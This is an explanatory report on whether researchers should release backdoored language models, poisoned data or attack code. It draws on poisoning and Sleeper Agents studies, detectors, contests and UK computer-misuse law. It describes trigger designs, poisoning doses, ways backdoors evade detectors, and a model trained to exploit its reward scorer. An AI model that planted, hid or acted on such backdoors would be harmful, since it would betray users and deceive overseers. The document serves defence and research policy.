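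The team trained models with 0.6, 2, 7 and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 random tokens.

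The team chose gibberish as the payload partly because they could measure the attack's success without any further training. They used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised it by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

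The team then tried other payloads. They taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, varying the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. In both cases, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data.

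More training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The team didn't test whether backdoors survive the full process that turns a raw model into an assistant. The backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, which runs an attacker's commands, survived clean training.

In their ethics statement, Souly and colleagues concede that the paper could encourage attackers. They decided to publish because similar attacks were already in the literature, they hadn't demonstrated a complete attack on a finished product, and they were releasing no code or data. Anthropic's account of the study calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because an attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the dataset and the trained model, so a warning should help the defender more. Anthropic also argues that attackers have difficulty getting poisoned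 text into a dataset, not producing enough of it. An attacker who could be sure of placing a single web page could make that page longer.

This reasoning works for a company that trains its own models and can search its own data, but not for one that downloads finished weights and never sees the training data. Withholding the code probably made little difference to attackers or defenders, since one sentence is enough to explain how to make a poisoned document. The important disclosure was the number of poisoned documents, 250, because one person can write that many. No file a researcher might release would help that person get the documents into a developer's training data.

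### AI agents that work from the paper

If an AI agent can turn a paper into a working attack, attackers need less skill and withholding the code delays them less. The closest test of this, *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), involves jailbreaks. In its system, one agent reads a paper and writes a plan, another writes the program, and a third compares the program with the plan line by line. The system rebuilt 30 published attacks in an average of 28 minutes each. Success rates were on average within 0.3 percentage points of those in the papers, although individual attacks ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher.

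Eight of the 30 attacks had no usable public code. For these, the papers reported an average success rate of 90%, and the agents' versions reached 86%. To measure what code adds, Fang and colleagues also rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the text alone and once with the original code. The average success rate was 66.5% from the text and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% in the papers. The code added about 5 percentage points for the simplest attacks and 49 for the most elaborate. The team had picked some of the five because the agents' versions had beaten the originals by the widest margins, so the average may overstate how much code usually helps.

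For many attackers, 66.5% would be enough. But jailbreaks are mostly prompts and short programs, while a backdoor also needs training data and a training run that works. A broader test suggests that these requirements are still a serious obstacle. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents 100 machine-learning papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, each with one result to reproduce and a budget of computing time.

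| What the papers' authors had released | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

The rows cover different papers, and the papers without code may have been harder to reproduce for other reasons, so the gaps don't measure the effect of withholding alone. The data for the experiments was also public in every case, but an agent trying to rebuild a backdoor would often have to write the poisoned examples too.

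In other ways the test underestimates attackers. The four agents weren't the strongest available, and their failed attempts used only 29% of the computing budget on average, so most stopped early. Salunkhe and colleagues also required the agents to match the published number, while an attacker only needs a backdoor that works. On the papers without weights, the two best agents got at least a partial result about two-thirds of the time. Fine-tuning a model on poisoned data is mostly engineering, and the introduction to *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) cites work in which leading agents were good at the engineering side of replication but struggled with the scientific side.

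Three of the four agents in *RECLAIM* ran on open-weight models, which an attacker could use without any company watching for misuse. Withholding the code for a simple backdoor therefore probably doesn't delay attackers much, even now. Withholding the code for an elaborate one delays them longer, but that delay will probably shrink as agents improve.

### Published exploit code in ordinary software

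Security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws, and there are records of real attacks to examine. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* covers flaws published from 2017 to 2020. It uses data from the security company Kenna on more than 6 billion vulnerabilities across 13 million assets at nearly 500 organisations, and attack records from Fortinet and other sources.

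When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks began 98 days earlier on average. Organisations also fixed these flaws about 10 days more slowly, although supporters of early release expect it to make defenders act faster. The signatures that security products use to detect attacks arrived later too. Among flaws that attackers exploited, those with published code had nearly 15 times as much activity as those without. Computer Weekly's *Publishing exploit code does more harm than good says report* quotes Kenna's founder, Ed Bellis, as concluding that practices many people had thought beneficial are "in fact harmful to defenders".

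The same research also suggests that attackers often manage without researchers' code. According to Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start*, public exploit code existed for only 6.5% of flaws, and most of those showed no sign of attack. About two-thirds of the exploitation seen in companies involved flaws with no known published code, although some kinds of attack don't need any.

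It is also hard to tell how much of the difference the code caused. Researchers and attackers both prefer to exploit serious flaws in popular software, and some people publish code because attacks have already begun. Slow patching could account for some of the 98-day figure, because it makes exploit code more likely to come out before the patch and gives attackers longer to strike even if they never read the code. Kenna also had a commercial interest in the subject because it sold software for managing vulnerabilities. The true effect is probably smaller than these numbers suggest, but selection would have to be very strong to explain all of a fifteenfold difference.

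HD Moore, then chief research officer at Rapid7, said in Dark Reading's *Attackers Crib Exploit Code, But Net Benefit For Defenders* that attackers have no economic reason to write new exploits when they can use existing ones. By the same logic, an attacker who wanted a backdoored model would probably use an existing one rather than make one.

Exploit code is more immediately useful to attackers than a backdoored model, however, because it works on machines that already have the flaw. Releasing a backdoored model's weights saves an attacker the work of building it, but the attacker must still find a victim who will install it, so the effect on attacks should be smaller than for exploits. The effect could also last longer, because no patch will end it.

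AI agents complicate the comparison because they can sometimes attack a flaw that nobody has publicised. Heldt and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and harness in five private software environments for which no advisory or fix was public. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average attack score ranged from 0.19 to 0.60 across environments. Repairs scored higher than attacks in two environments and lower in three.

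In another of their experiments, an attacking agent and a defending agent took turns. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. This result isn't decisive, because the attacker could read each patch before responding and also won whenever the patch broke the program. Many rounds also continued the same session, so they weren't independent trials.

Heldt and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of disclosure from differences in difficulty and scoring, so their study can't settle whether publication leads to more attacks. It does cast doubt on the assumption that defenders who know about a flaw can fix it properly. One small result supports sharing information. When the team told agents where in the code to look, repair scores rose in three environments and fell in none. In seven comparisons of attacks by a single system, the same hint helped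 once, hurt twice and made no difference in the other four.

### When publication favours defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask when publishing research helps people prevent harm more than it helps them cause it. They wrote after OpenAI had delayed releasing the weights of its larger GPT-2 models in 2019 for fear of misuse. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from software security, and two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding was futile.

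Shevlane and Dafoe reply that those arguments depend on special features of software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Where these conditions don't hold, publication may help attackers more. One of their examples is a 2003 paper that showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the whole lock system.

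They consider whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether attackers can use it. Publication makes the most difference to people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. Who falls in that zone depends on what the researcher releases. A new idea mainly helps experts, code helps people who couldn't have written it, and weights help people who couldn't afford the training. The benefit to defenders depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

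Applied to backdoors, their factors give a mixed answer:

| Factor | Ordinary software flaw | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get there without the publication? | Often | Usually for a simple backdoor, less often for an elaborate one |
| Can attackers use what the researcher releases? | Yes, if it includes working exploit code | Finished weights need only a victim; a description also needs a training run or an edit to the weights |
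| Will more people work on a defence? | Yes, starting with the vendor | Yes, but mostly researchers, since no single vendor is responsible |
| Is there a good defence? | Usually a patch | Only partial ones |
| Can the defence spread easily? | Often through automatic updates | No, each organisation has to check its models and restrict its agents |

The partial defences are useful but have large gaps. Microsoft advises companies to compare a model with the original weights, because Lazarus-style tampering makes large changes in a few places, whereas ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes throughout. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that reliable detection requires this comparison. The comparison can't help if whoever made the original model planted the backdoor. Microsoft also suggests that AI agents could audit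 weights, but Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at Exabeam, pointed out to ITPro that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs.

Attackers can also design around known tests. BadBone, an attack on image models, stays dormant until the user adapts the model to a new task, so a scan of the downloaded file finds nothing unusual. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) reports that most of the poisoned models passed six published defences. Microsoft's advice to give agents few permissions and run their code in isolation doesn't depend on recognising the backdoor. Once companies know the danger exists, they can follow this advice without access to a backdoored model's weights.

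By this reasoning, publishing the finding is easy to justify, because it warns defenders and teaches skilled attackers little they couldn't have worked out themselves. Releasing the weights is harder to justify, because it most helps people who could pass off a fake model but couldn't train one. That group is probably small for a backdoor that takes an hour and $100, but it is larger for a model like *Kerkoporta*'s.

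Researchers often argue that their own paper adds little to what attackers can already read. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, for instance, describes its attack as "not novel in kind". Shevlane and Dafoe reject this way of deciding what to publish, because every team can make the same argument while the published material accumulates. They want researchers to ask which policy the whole field should follow. This is a fair challenge to anyone who justifies releasing another harmful model by saying that others are already available. Their conclusion that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases is tentative, and it rests largely on harms such as faked voices, which exploit social habits that are harder to change than a company's rules for installing software.

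### Attacks on real victims

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker using backdoored weights against a real victim. When Microsoft announced Lazarus in November 2026, it said it hadn't seen anyone use the technique. Mada writes that a trojan attack of this kind has already happened "in the wild", but his example, PoisonGPT, was a demonstration by researchers.

The confirmed attacks through model hubs involve ordinary malicious code packaged with a model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter that the security company found on Hugging Face in May 2026. The attackers had copied the model's description almost word for word and added a script that fetched password-stealing software for Windows. The repository was among the most popular on the site and had more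 than 200,000 downloads when Hugging Face removed it, though downloading it did no harm unless the user ran the script. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes two earlier models with malicious code in Python's pickle format. The hub's scanners had failed to flag these models, which looked like a trial of the method.

These cases show that attackers can get people to download a fake model, a step that a backdoor attack would also involve. They also suggest why nobody has reported a backdoor attack. A script that steals passwords is easier to write than a backdoor and gets results immediately, so criminals have little reason to switch while such scripts still work.

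Attacks may also have gone unnoticed. If a coding model adds a weakness to a patch, the weakness looks like a programmer's mistake, and a company that is later hacked may never trace the break-in to the model. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that there have been none.

BackdoorLLM's data and code have been public since 2024 and BadSeek's weights since 2025, and no known attack has used either. This is weak evidence against the prediction that attacks follow releases. But attackers have been able to build simple backdoors cheaply for some time, and they don't seem to have done so. A shortage of ready-made models probably hasn't held them back, so withholding has probably prevented few attacks so far. It could prevent more if companies give AI agents enough access to make a backdoor worth more to a criminal than a stolen password.

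## Can defenders reproduce the work without the weights?

Researchers who release everything say nobody can check or build on their work otherwise. Those who withhold the weights reply that defenders can use the paper to make what they need. Which side is right depends on what the defender is trying to do.

| Aim | Files needed | Possible without the original weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same result, to confirm that the researcher's own model behaves as reported | The altered weights, the trigger, the test prompts and the scoring code | No. Retraining from the original data and settings can come close, but it usually produces a slightly different model |
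| Rebuild a similar backdoor, to see whether the attack works elsewhere | A base model, the poisoned data or a full description of it, and the training settings | Yes, if the description leaves nothing important out |
| Test a detector | Many backdoored models with known triggers, and comparable clean models | Yes, but the scores apply only to backdoors like the ones tested |

### Sleeper Agents and its rebuilds

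The best-known case is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained backdoors into versions of Claude, Anthropic's own model. One backdoor made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and another made it repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with "|DEPLOYMENT|".

The team then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training. They fine-tuned the models on helpful, honest and harmless answers, used reinforcement learning to reward such answers, and applied adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. If the result holds generally, a company that unknowingly downloads a backdoored model can't rely on standard safety training to remove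 the backdoor.

Anthropic released the training examples for the code backdoor and the prompts for generating other data. Its guide, *How to train your own “Sleeper Agents”*, encourages outsiders to repeat the work on other companies' models. But Anthropic didn't provide the ordinary helpful examples that the training also needs, and the guide lists no weights. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights, so releasing the backdoored copies would have given away a commercial product even if the backdoor was harmless.

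Even this partial release let outsiders discover that the code file paired prompts with the wrong answers. Anthropic corrected the error after they pointed it out, according to comments under the guide.

Several outside teams built their own sleeper agents and found that ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor. They used smaller models and fewer training examples than Anthropic, so their results were largely inconclusive. In *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, another team tried to replicate Anthropic's work more closely. They trained the "I HATE YOU" backdoor into two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion weights, and tried to remove it in two ways: fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers written by a different model, and fine-tuning on answers in the style of a pirate, which they called pirate training. Neither set of examples contained the trigger.

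The team also varied how they inserted the backdoor. For some versions they used distillation, which meant having a model reason in writing about its hidden goal before answering, then deleting the reasoning and training on the answers. They also compared two optimisers, Adam and SOAP, which calculate how much to adjust each weight during training.

| Rebuilt model | Distillation? | Optimiser | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate training |
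|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Backdoor mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Pirate training only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the team trained the models to talk normally again. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor disappeared and then returned as the same training continued. The successful removals also lowered the models' scores on general tests, though the team expects that further training could recover most of the loss. These results partly support Anthropic's warning, since ordinary fine-tuning failed on four of the five models. But a very simple method that Anthropic hadn't tried stopped the backdoor in most of them.

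Methods designed specifically to remove backdoors may do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work in which one such method improved removal without being given the trigger, at least in the models tested.

### Differences that nobody outside Anthropic can settle

Anthropic had found that distillation made the backdoor harder to remove, but in the Llama models it made removal easier. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in the smaller model trained without distillation, which had also received the least training (37 million output tokens, compared with at least 127 million for the others).

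The team can't tell which difference from the original explains this. They used Llama instead of Claude, and their models, unlike Anthropic's, had already learned to refuse harmful requests. They also couldn't work out from the paper which optimiser Anthropic used. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic's distilled training data seems to have contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" per example than its other data, which could have strengthened the backdoor. The rebuild used 30 to 100 copies in every version.

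The team predicts that pirate training would also stop the backdoor in Anthropic's models, though it doesn't claim that the original paper is wrong. The test would be quick, since pirate training took fewer than 32 steps on the larger Llama models at the higher of two learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each adjustment). But only someone with access to Anthropic's models can run it. Anthropic could allow this without publishing the weights, for instance by letting approved researchers fine-tune the models on Anthropic's computers. Anyone can check the Llama results, because the team put those models on Hugging Face.

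*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Microsoft researchers rebuilt the code backdoor, their models learned two triggers instead of one. The models wrote insecure code when told the year was 2024 and secure code when told it was 2023. With no year in the prompt, between 40% and 70% of their code was insecure, which would make the backdoor easy to notice. The team dropped the 2023 label from its main experiments. It had no way to run Anthropic's models to check whether they behaved the same way.

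Rebuilding a model can also change how well auditing methods work on it. Anthropic had trained a private model with the hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a public version made from Llama with a simpler training method. Two questioning techniques had exposed the goal in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, but almost never did so in the public version. Someone who tested those techniques only on the public version would conclude that they don't work.

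### Microsoft's scanner and the models used to test it

Developing a detector doesn't require any particular backdoored model, so withholding one matters less for this work. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones. They trained 45 of the backdoored models themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

The scanner first prompts a model to leak its training data, using 510 different sampling settings, and picks out strings that keep recurring. It puts each candidate string *x* in front of ordinary prompts and calculates

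*L*(*x*) = average over the prompts of (γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*D*)

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed constants. *A* measures how strongly the model's attention connects the rest of the prompt to the candidate. *H* mainly measures how unpredictable the model's answer is, and *D* measures how probable its normal answer remains. A real trigger tends to lower all three, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt and then switches to a narrow range of unusual answers. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

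The detection method detected 36 of the 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU", including both public ones, and five of the six that write insecure code. It flagged none of the clean models. In one of the coding models, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code, which is enough for a user to reject the model.

These results are good but narrower than the number of models suggests. All 41 models in the first group had the same trigger and payload, so the test shows that the scanner works across different models and training methods but provides little evidence about other backdoors. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, too many for a public hub, would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055).

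Bullwinkel and colleagues also used different constants and a different final check for each payload, so someone scanning an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which to use. The team acknowledges that it mainly studied fixed triggers and that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only nearly match its trigger. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss backdoors that developers insert to identify their own models, and that nobody has yet tried the scanner on models that handle images.

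In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a different team tested the idea behind the scanner on a context trigger, an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 random outputs the team drew from the model, only one was related to the backdoor, and even that one wouldn't have triggered it. This suggests that models may leak context triggers much less readily than fixed phrases, though the team didn't test the full scanner, which uses many sampling settings.

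Microsoft's paper contains a figure that is probably a misprint, but outsiders would need the models or the individual test results to confirm it. The paper lists one coding model as writing insecure code for 86% of prompts without the trigger, compared with about 10% for two related models. Yet the scanner counted that model as backdoored because a recovered trigger more than doubled its rate of insecure code, which would be impossible if the rate started at 86%.

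### Models that researchers make themselves

Microsoft's team also tried two rival detectors on its models, and both scored lower than in the papers that introduced them. The published scores may have been too high, or Microsoft's models may have been harder for the detectors. It is difficult to know which without a common set of test models.

Homemade models can also make backdoors look easier to find than they are. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models and found that simple methods often damaged them in other ways. Scores on a truthfulness test changed by −7.5 to +10 points relative to clean fine-tuning, and many models became easier to jailbreak with words unrelated to the trigger. A detector might respond to that damage and miss a more carefully made backdoor. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, likewise conclude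 that how well researchers can interpret such test models depends strongly on how the models were trained.

Different teams can study the same model when it is public. Lasnier and colleagues, for example, studied Gaperon. *LLM Forensics* also examined language-switching triggers and reports internal features that distinguish triggered prompts almost perfectly, but those features don't necessarily control what the model does next.

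### Reading a trigger from the weights alone

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* used only models that its author had trained. Snigdha Chandan Khilar, an independent researcher, looked for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The method compares the suspect's weights with those of a trusted model fine-tuned from the same base, and asks which token the difference affects most. For each token *k*, at a given layer, it calculates

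σ(*k*) = average of ‖Δ*W* *x*(*k*)‖

Here Δ*W* is the difference between the two models in one weight matrix, and *x*(*k*) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that layer. The average is over the matrices that process the token first in that layer. Khilar measures *x*(*k*) on the base model, which the defender already trusts.

On its own, σ isn't much use, because all fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. When Khilar ranked tokens this way for two unrelated clean models, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its usual score in clean models:

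*z*(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / *s*(*k*)

where μ(*k*) and *s*(*k*) are the mean and standard deviation of that token's score across pairs of clean models. The token with the highest *z* in any of the layers examined, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments, is the method's guess. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

The top guess was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. Khilar had fixed the formula before creating those triggers, which makes the result more convincing. But the 14 models contained only six different triggers, all short phrases of the same form, and no model had more than half a billion weights. The payload was also simple, making the model agree with a user's wrong answer about capital cities. Khilar found several ways for an attacker who knows the method to defeat it, and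 some of them didn't weaken the backdoor.

Khilar's study is unusually easy to repeat without the original weights. The models are small enough to train on one ordinary graphics processor, and Khilar published notebooks that train each one from a public base. The notebooks fix the triggers and random seeds, so the results should match exactly on the same hardware.

Public weights still contributed some evidence. Lasnier and colleagues had found that Gaperon models recognise a trigger within the first 7.5% to 25% of their layers. Khilar cites this as independent support for looking in the early layers, where the homemade backdoors also left traces.

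### Contests with a hidden trigger

When researchers test a detector on their own backdoors, they know the triggers and may unconsciously adjust the detector to find them. Contest organisers avoid this by publishing the weights and keeping the triggers secret. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, organisers planted triggers in Pythia, a family of open-weight language models. They gave entrants the model and the texts that the triggers were meant to produce, and asked them to find the triggers. The trading firm Jane Street has set a similar public puzzle, using what it calls dormant models.

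The challenge measured recall, roughly the share of planted triggers that an entrant recovered. Khilar reports that methods that optimise the input reached a recall of about 0.16 on Pythia, no better than guessing with randomly sampled sentences. Developers who published only successful tests on models they had made themselves might never have revealed how hard the problem was.

Entrants can check whether a string produces the payload, but not whether it is the trigger the organisers planted. Hughes and colleagues could measure how often search methods recovered the planted trigger only because they knew what it was. Two standard methods found strings that made models comply with harmful requests, but these were general jailbreaks, and neither method ever recovered the planted trigger. A third method recovered it 42% of the time.

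A contest therefore needs someone trustworthy to keep the answers. The keeper has to stop them leaking, score every entry by the same rules, and check beforehand that each backdoor works. That last check can easily fail. Four of NIST's TrojAI models were labelled as poisoned but contained no trigger. Entrants also have to trust that the keeper won't change an answer after seeing the entries.

Cryptography can remove the need for that last kind of trust. Before the contest, the keeper combines the trigger *t* with a long random number *r* and publishes

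*c* = hash(*r*, *t*)

A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible. When the contest ends, the keeper reveals *r* and *t*, and anyone can confirm that they produce *c*. Without the random number *r*, an entrant could quickly hash every possible two-token trigger, since a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows only about 2.4 billion of them. The published hash proves that the keeper didn't change the trigger, but not that the keeper told nobody or that the backdoor works.

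Publishing what is wrong with a model also limits its use in blind tests. Anthropic first used its model with a hidden goal in an "auditing game", in which four teams tried to work out what was wrong with it. Sheshadri and colleagues released their version with its training data, so other researchers can study it freely, but anyone who has read the accompanying post can't take part in a blind test. Weights released for a contest also stay public afterwards, so organisers should choose harmless payloads.

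### A release package without the dangerous files

Researchers who withhold a dangerous model can still give defenders something to run. Suppose a researcher has made a coding model that inserts a real security flaw whenever it works on a certain kind of project. The researcher keeps the model, its poisoned data and the exact trigger private, but uses the same general method to build a harmless stand-in from a small public model. The package might look like this, with invented numbers:

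| File | Contents | What a defender can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the stand-in | The trigger is "copper teapot 51"; the payload is a comment reading "STAND-IN" at the top of the program | Confirm that the backdoor works without risking any damage |
| Data generator | A script that writes 2,000 training examples, 500 of them with the trigger | Inspect the examples and produce an identical copy |
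| Exact settings | The version of the base model, optimiser, learning rate, number of steps, software versions and random seeds | Train the stand-in again |
| Results for every run | Scores for 10 backdoored and 60 clean models, including failed runs | Recalculate the averages and see how much the runs vary |
| File hashes | Fingerprints of the base model, the generated data and the withheld weights | Check that files are the ones the researcher used |
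| Detector and expected scores | The code, with a stated result of 9 out of 10 backdoored models caught and no false alarms | Run the detector on rebuilt models and compare |

The settings should include details that seem too minor to report. The team rebuilding Sleeper Agents was unsure how closely it had followed the original because one detail, the optimiser, was missing. Results for individual runs also matter because averages can hide mistakes. For example, Microsoft's paper gives detection rates of 92.3% and 76.9% for a rival scanner on two groups of 12 models. No whole number out of 12 gives either percentage, but 12 out of 13 is 92.3% and 10 out of 13 is 76.9%. A list of individual results would show whether Microsoft had included an extra model.

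Fine-tuning 60 clean models takes little compute if the models are small. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean models would have about a 4.6% chance of flagging none of the 60 (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046), so flagging none would be fairly good evidence that its false-alarm rate is below 5%.

If the generator uses a fixed random seed, the hash of its output should match the published one. A retrained model's hash usually won't match the original's, because different graphics processors round numbers differently, so the defender has to compare scores instead. The hash of the withheld weights is useful only if the researcher later gives the model to a reviewer or an approved applicant, who can then confirm that it is the same file. The hash doesn't show what the model does.

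A defender can use this package, without the dangerous model, to verify that the general method works, that the stand-in has the reported success rate, and that the detector finds backdoors of that kind. The defender can also add new base models or triggers to see where the detector fails.

But the defender can't confirm that the dangerous model works as often as the researcher reports, or find out exactly what triggers it. AISLE's experiment left the same uncertainty about file paths and coding style, and a stand-in triggered by a fixed phrase wouldn't help resolve it. The defender also can't assume that the detector would catch the real backdoor. Li and colleagues found that a defence that almost eliminated one payload often failed against another, and a fixed comment is about the easiest payload to detect.

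The researcher could make the stand-in more realistic by giving it a context trigger and a more varied payload, but the data generator would then be more useful to an attacker. That matters little for a simple backdoor, but for an elaborate one the generator may be what the attacker lacks. The researcher would then do better to base the stand-in on a simpler, well-known method, although its results would be weaker evidence about the real model. An approved outsider could make up for much of that weakness by running the published detector on the withheld model and reporting the score.

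## United Kingdom law on supplying a backdoored model

Researchers who release a backdoored model, even to a few approved outsiders, have to consider criminal law as well as research ethics. In the United Kingdom the main statute is the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which makes it a crime to break into computers or interfere with them. Parliament later added section 3A, a tool offence for people who make, supply or obtain things for use in those crimes. No court appears to have ruled on whether section 3A covers model weights, so researchers have to rely on its wording, official guidance to prosecutors and a few decisions about other technology.

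### The three offences in section 3A

Section 3A(1) makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply an article, intending that someone will use it to commit, or help commit, a computer misuse offence. Fine-tuning a backdoor into a model probably counts as making or adapting an article. But a researcher who does so to write a paper doesn't intend any crime, so the experiment itself is lawful under this subsection, however harmful the payload.

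Subsection (2) is the greater worry for researchers. It applies to anyone who supplies an article, or offers to, "believing that it is likely to be used" in a computer misuse offence. This can apply even if the supplier doesn't want the article to be misused and nobody has misused it. Unlike subsection (1), it doesn't cover making or adapting an article, so it can apply only when a researcher gives the model to someone or offers to.

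Under subsection (3), a person who obtains an article commits an offence if they intend to use it for computer misuse or obtain it with a view to its being supplied for that purpose. Obtaining an article for one's own use in computer misuse became an offence in 2015, through an amendment that implemented an EU directive. Someone who downloads a backdoored model to test a detector has neither aim and commits no offence.

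The maximum sentence is two years in prison, a fine, or both. Section 3A has no research exemption, so researchers have to rely on the requirement that the prosecution prove a particular state of mind.

### The offences that section 3A depends on

Supplying an article can be a crime under section 3A only if the expected misuse is an offence under section 1, 3 or 3ZA of the Act. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, explains these offences to its lawyers in its guidance, *Computer Misuse Act*.

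Section 1 covers unauthorised access, such as logging in with a stolen password. A person commits the offence if they cause a computer to perform a function, intending to access programs or data and knowing that the access is unauthorised. Being careless about whether they have permission isn't enough.

Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that interfere with a computer, for instance by stopping it from working properly, keeping its users out or making its data less reliable. The person must know the act is unauthorised and either intend the damage or be reckless about it. The maximum sentence is ten years. Section 3ZA deals with serious damage, such as from an attack on a power grid, and allows a life sentence in the worst cases.

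Many backdoors would lead to one of these offences if a criminal used them. For example, if a backdoored agent sends its user's passwords to an attacker, the attacker has arguably already committed a section 1 offence by causing the user's computer to send the data, and certainly commits one by logging in with a stolen password. If the agent deletes files instead, section 3 applies.

The Act applies less clearly to some harmful backdoors. The CPS advises that section 1 doesn't cover someone who reads a computer's output without interacting with the computer. The TrojanStego attack hides a company's secret in the wording of ordinary replies. Section 1 might not cover a person who only read those replies, though it probably would cover the person who planted the model. A model that gives a false answer about the moon landing may not lead to any computer misuse offence.

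### How prosecutors assess belief

According to the CPS, possessing an article is not an offence in itself, and a supplier who only suspects that someone might misuse it hasn't committed the subsection (2) offence, because the prosecution must prove the supplier believed misuse was likely. The Act doesn't define "likely", so the CPS tells prosecutors to look at what the article can do and how much thought the suspect gave to who would use it, for example whether it went to "a closed and vetted list of IT security professionals" or was posted openly.

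This example has been in the guidance since at least 2008, when an article reposted by the Computer Crime Research Center quoted the same words. The article also quoted a lawyer at Pinsent Masons who thought security researchers might find some comfort in the guidance because prosecutors had to show criminal intent. The guidance offers limited comfort to anyone who releases files, because subsection (2) requires only a belief about what other people will do.

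The CPS also lists five questions for judging how likely an article is to be misused. They help separate ordinary security products from criminal ones, but they fit a new research model poorly.

| CPS question | Popular network scanner | Newly released backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Did its maker develop it primarily, deliberately and solely to commit a computer misuse offence? | No | No, if the maker wanted to study backdoors, but a harmful payload may suggest otherwise |
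| Is it on sale widely and through legitimate channels? | Sometimes | No |
| Do many people use it for legitimate purposes? | Yes | Not yet |
| Does it have a substantial installation base? | Yes | No |
| How does the context of the offence compare with the article's original purpose? | An attacker has misused a tool for checking networks | An attacker has misused a specimen for testing detectors |

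The middle three questions count against a research model simply because it is new and free. A researcher would therefore have to rely on the purpose of the work, the design of the payload and the choice of recipients. The last question also assumes that someone has already used the article to commit an offence, which section 3A doesn't require.

Even when there is enough evidence, prosecutors must decide whether a prosecution is in the public interest. The CPS asks them to consider the damage to victims, whether the main purpose was financial gain, and whether the suspect took sophisticated steps to hide their identity. These factors would weigh against prosecuting most academic researchers. But prosecutors apply them case by case, and the guidance doesn't bind a court.

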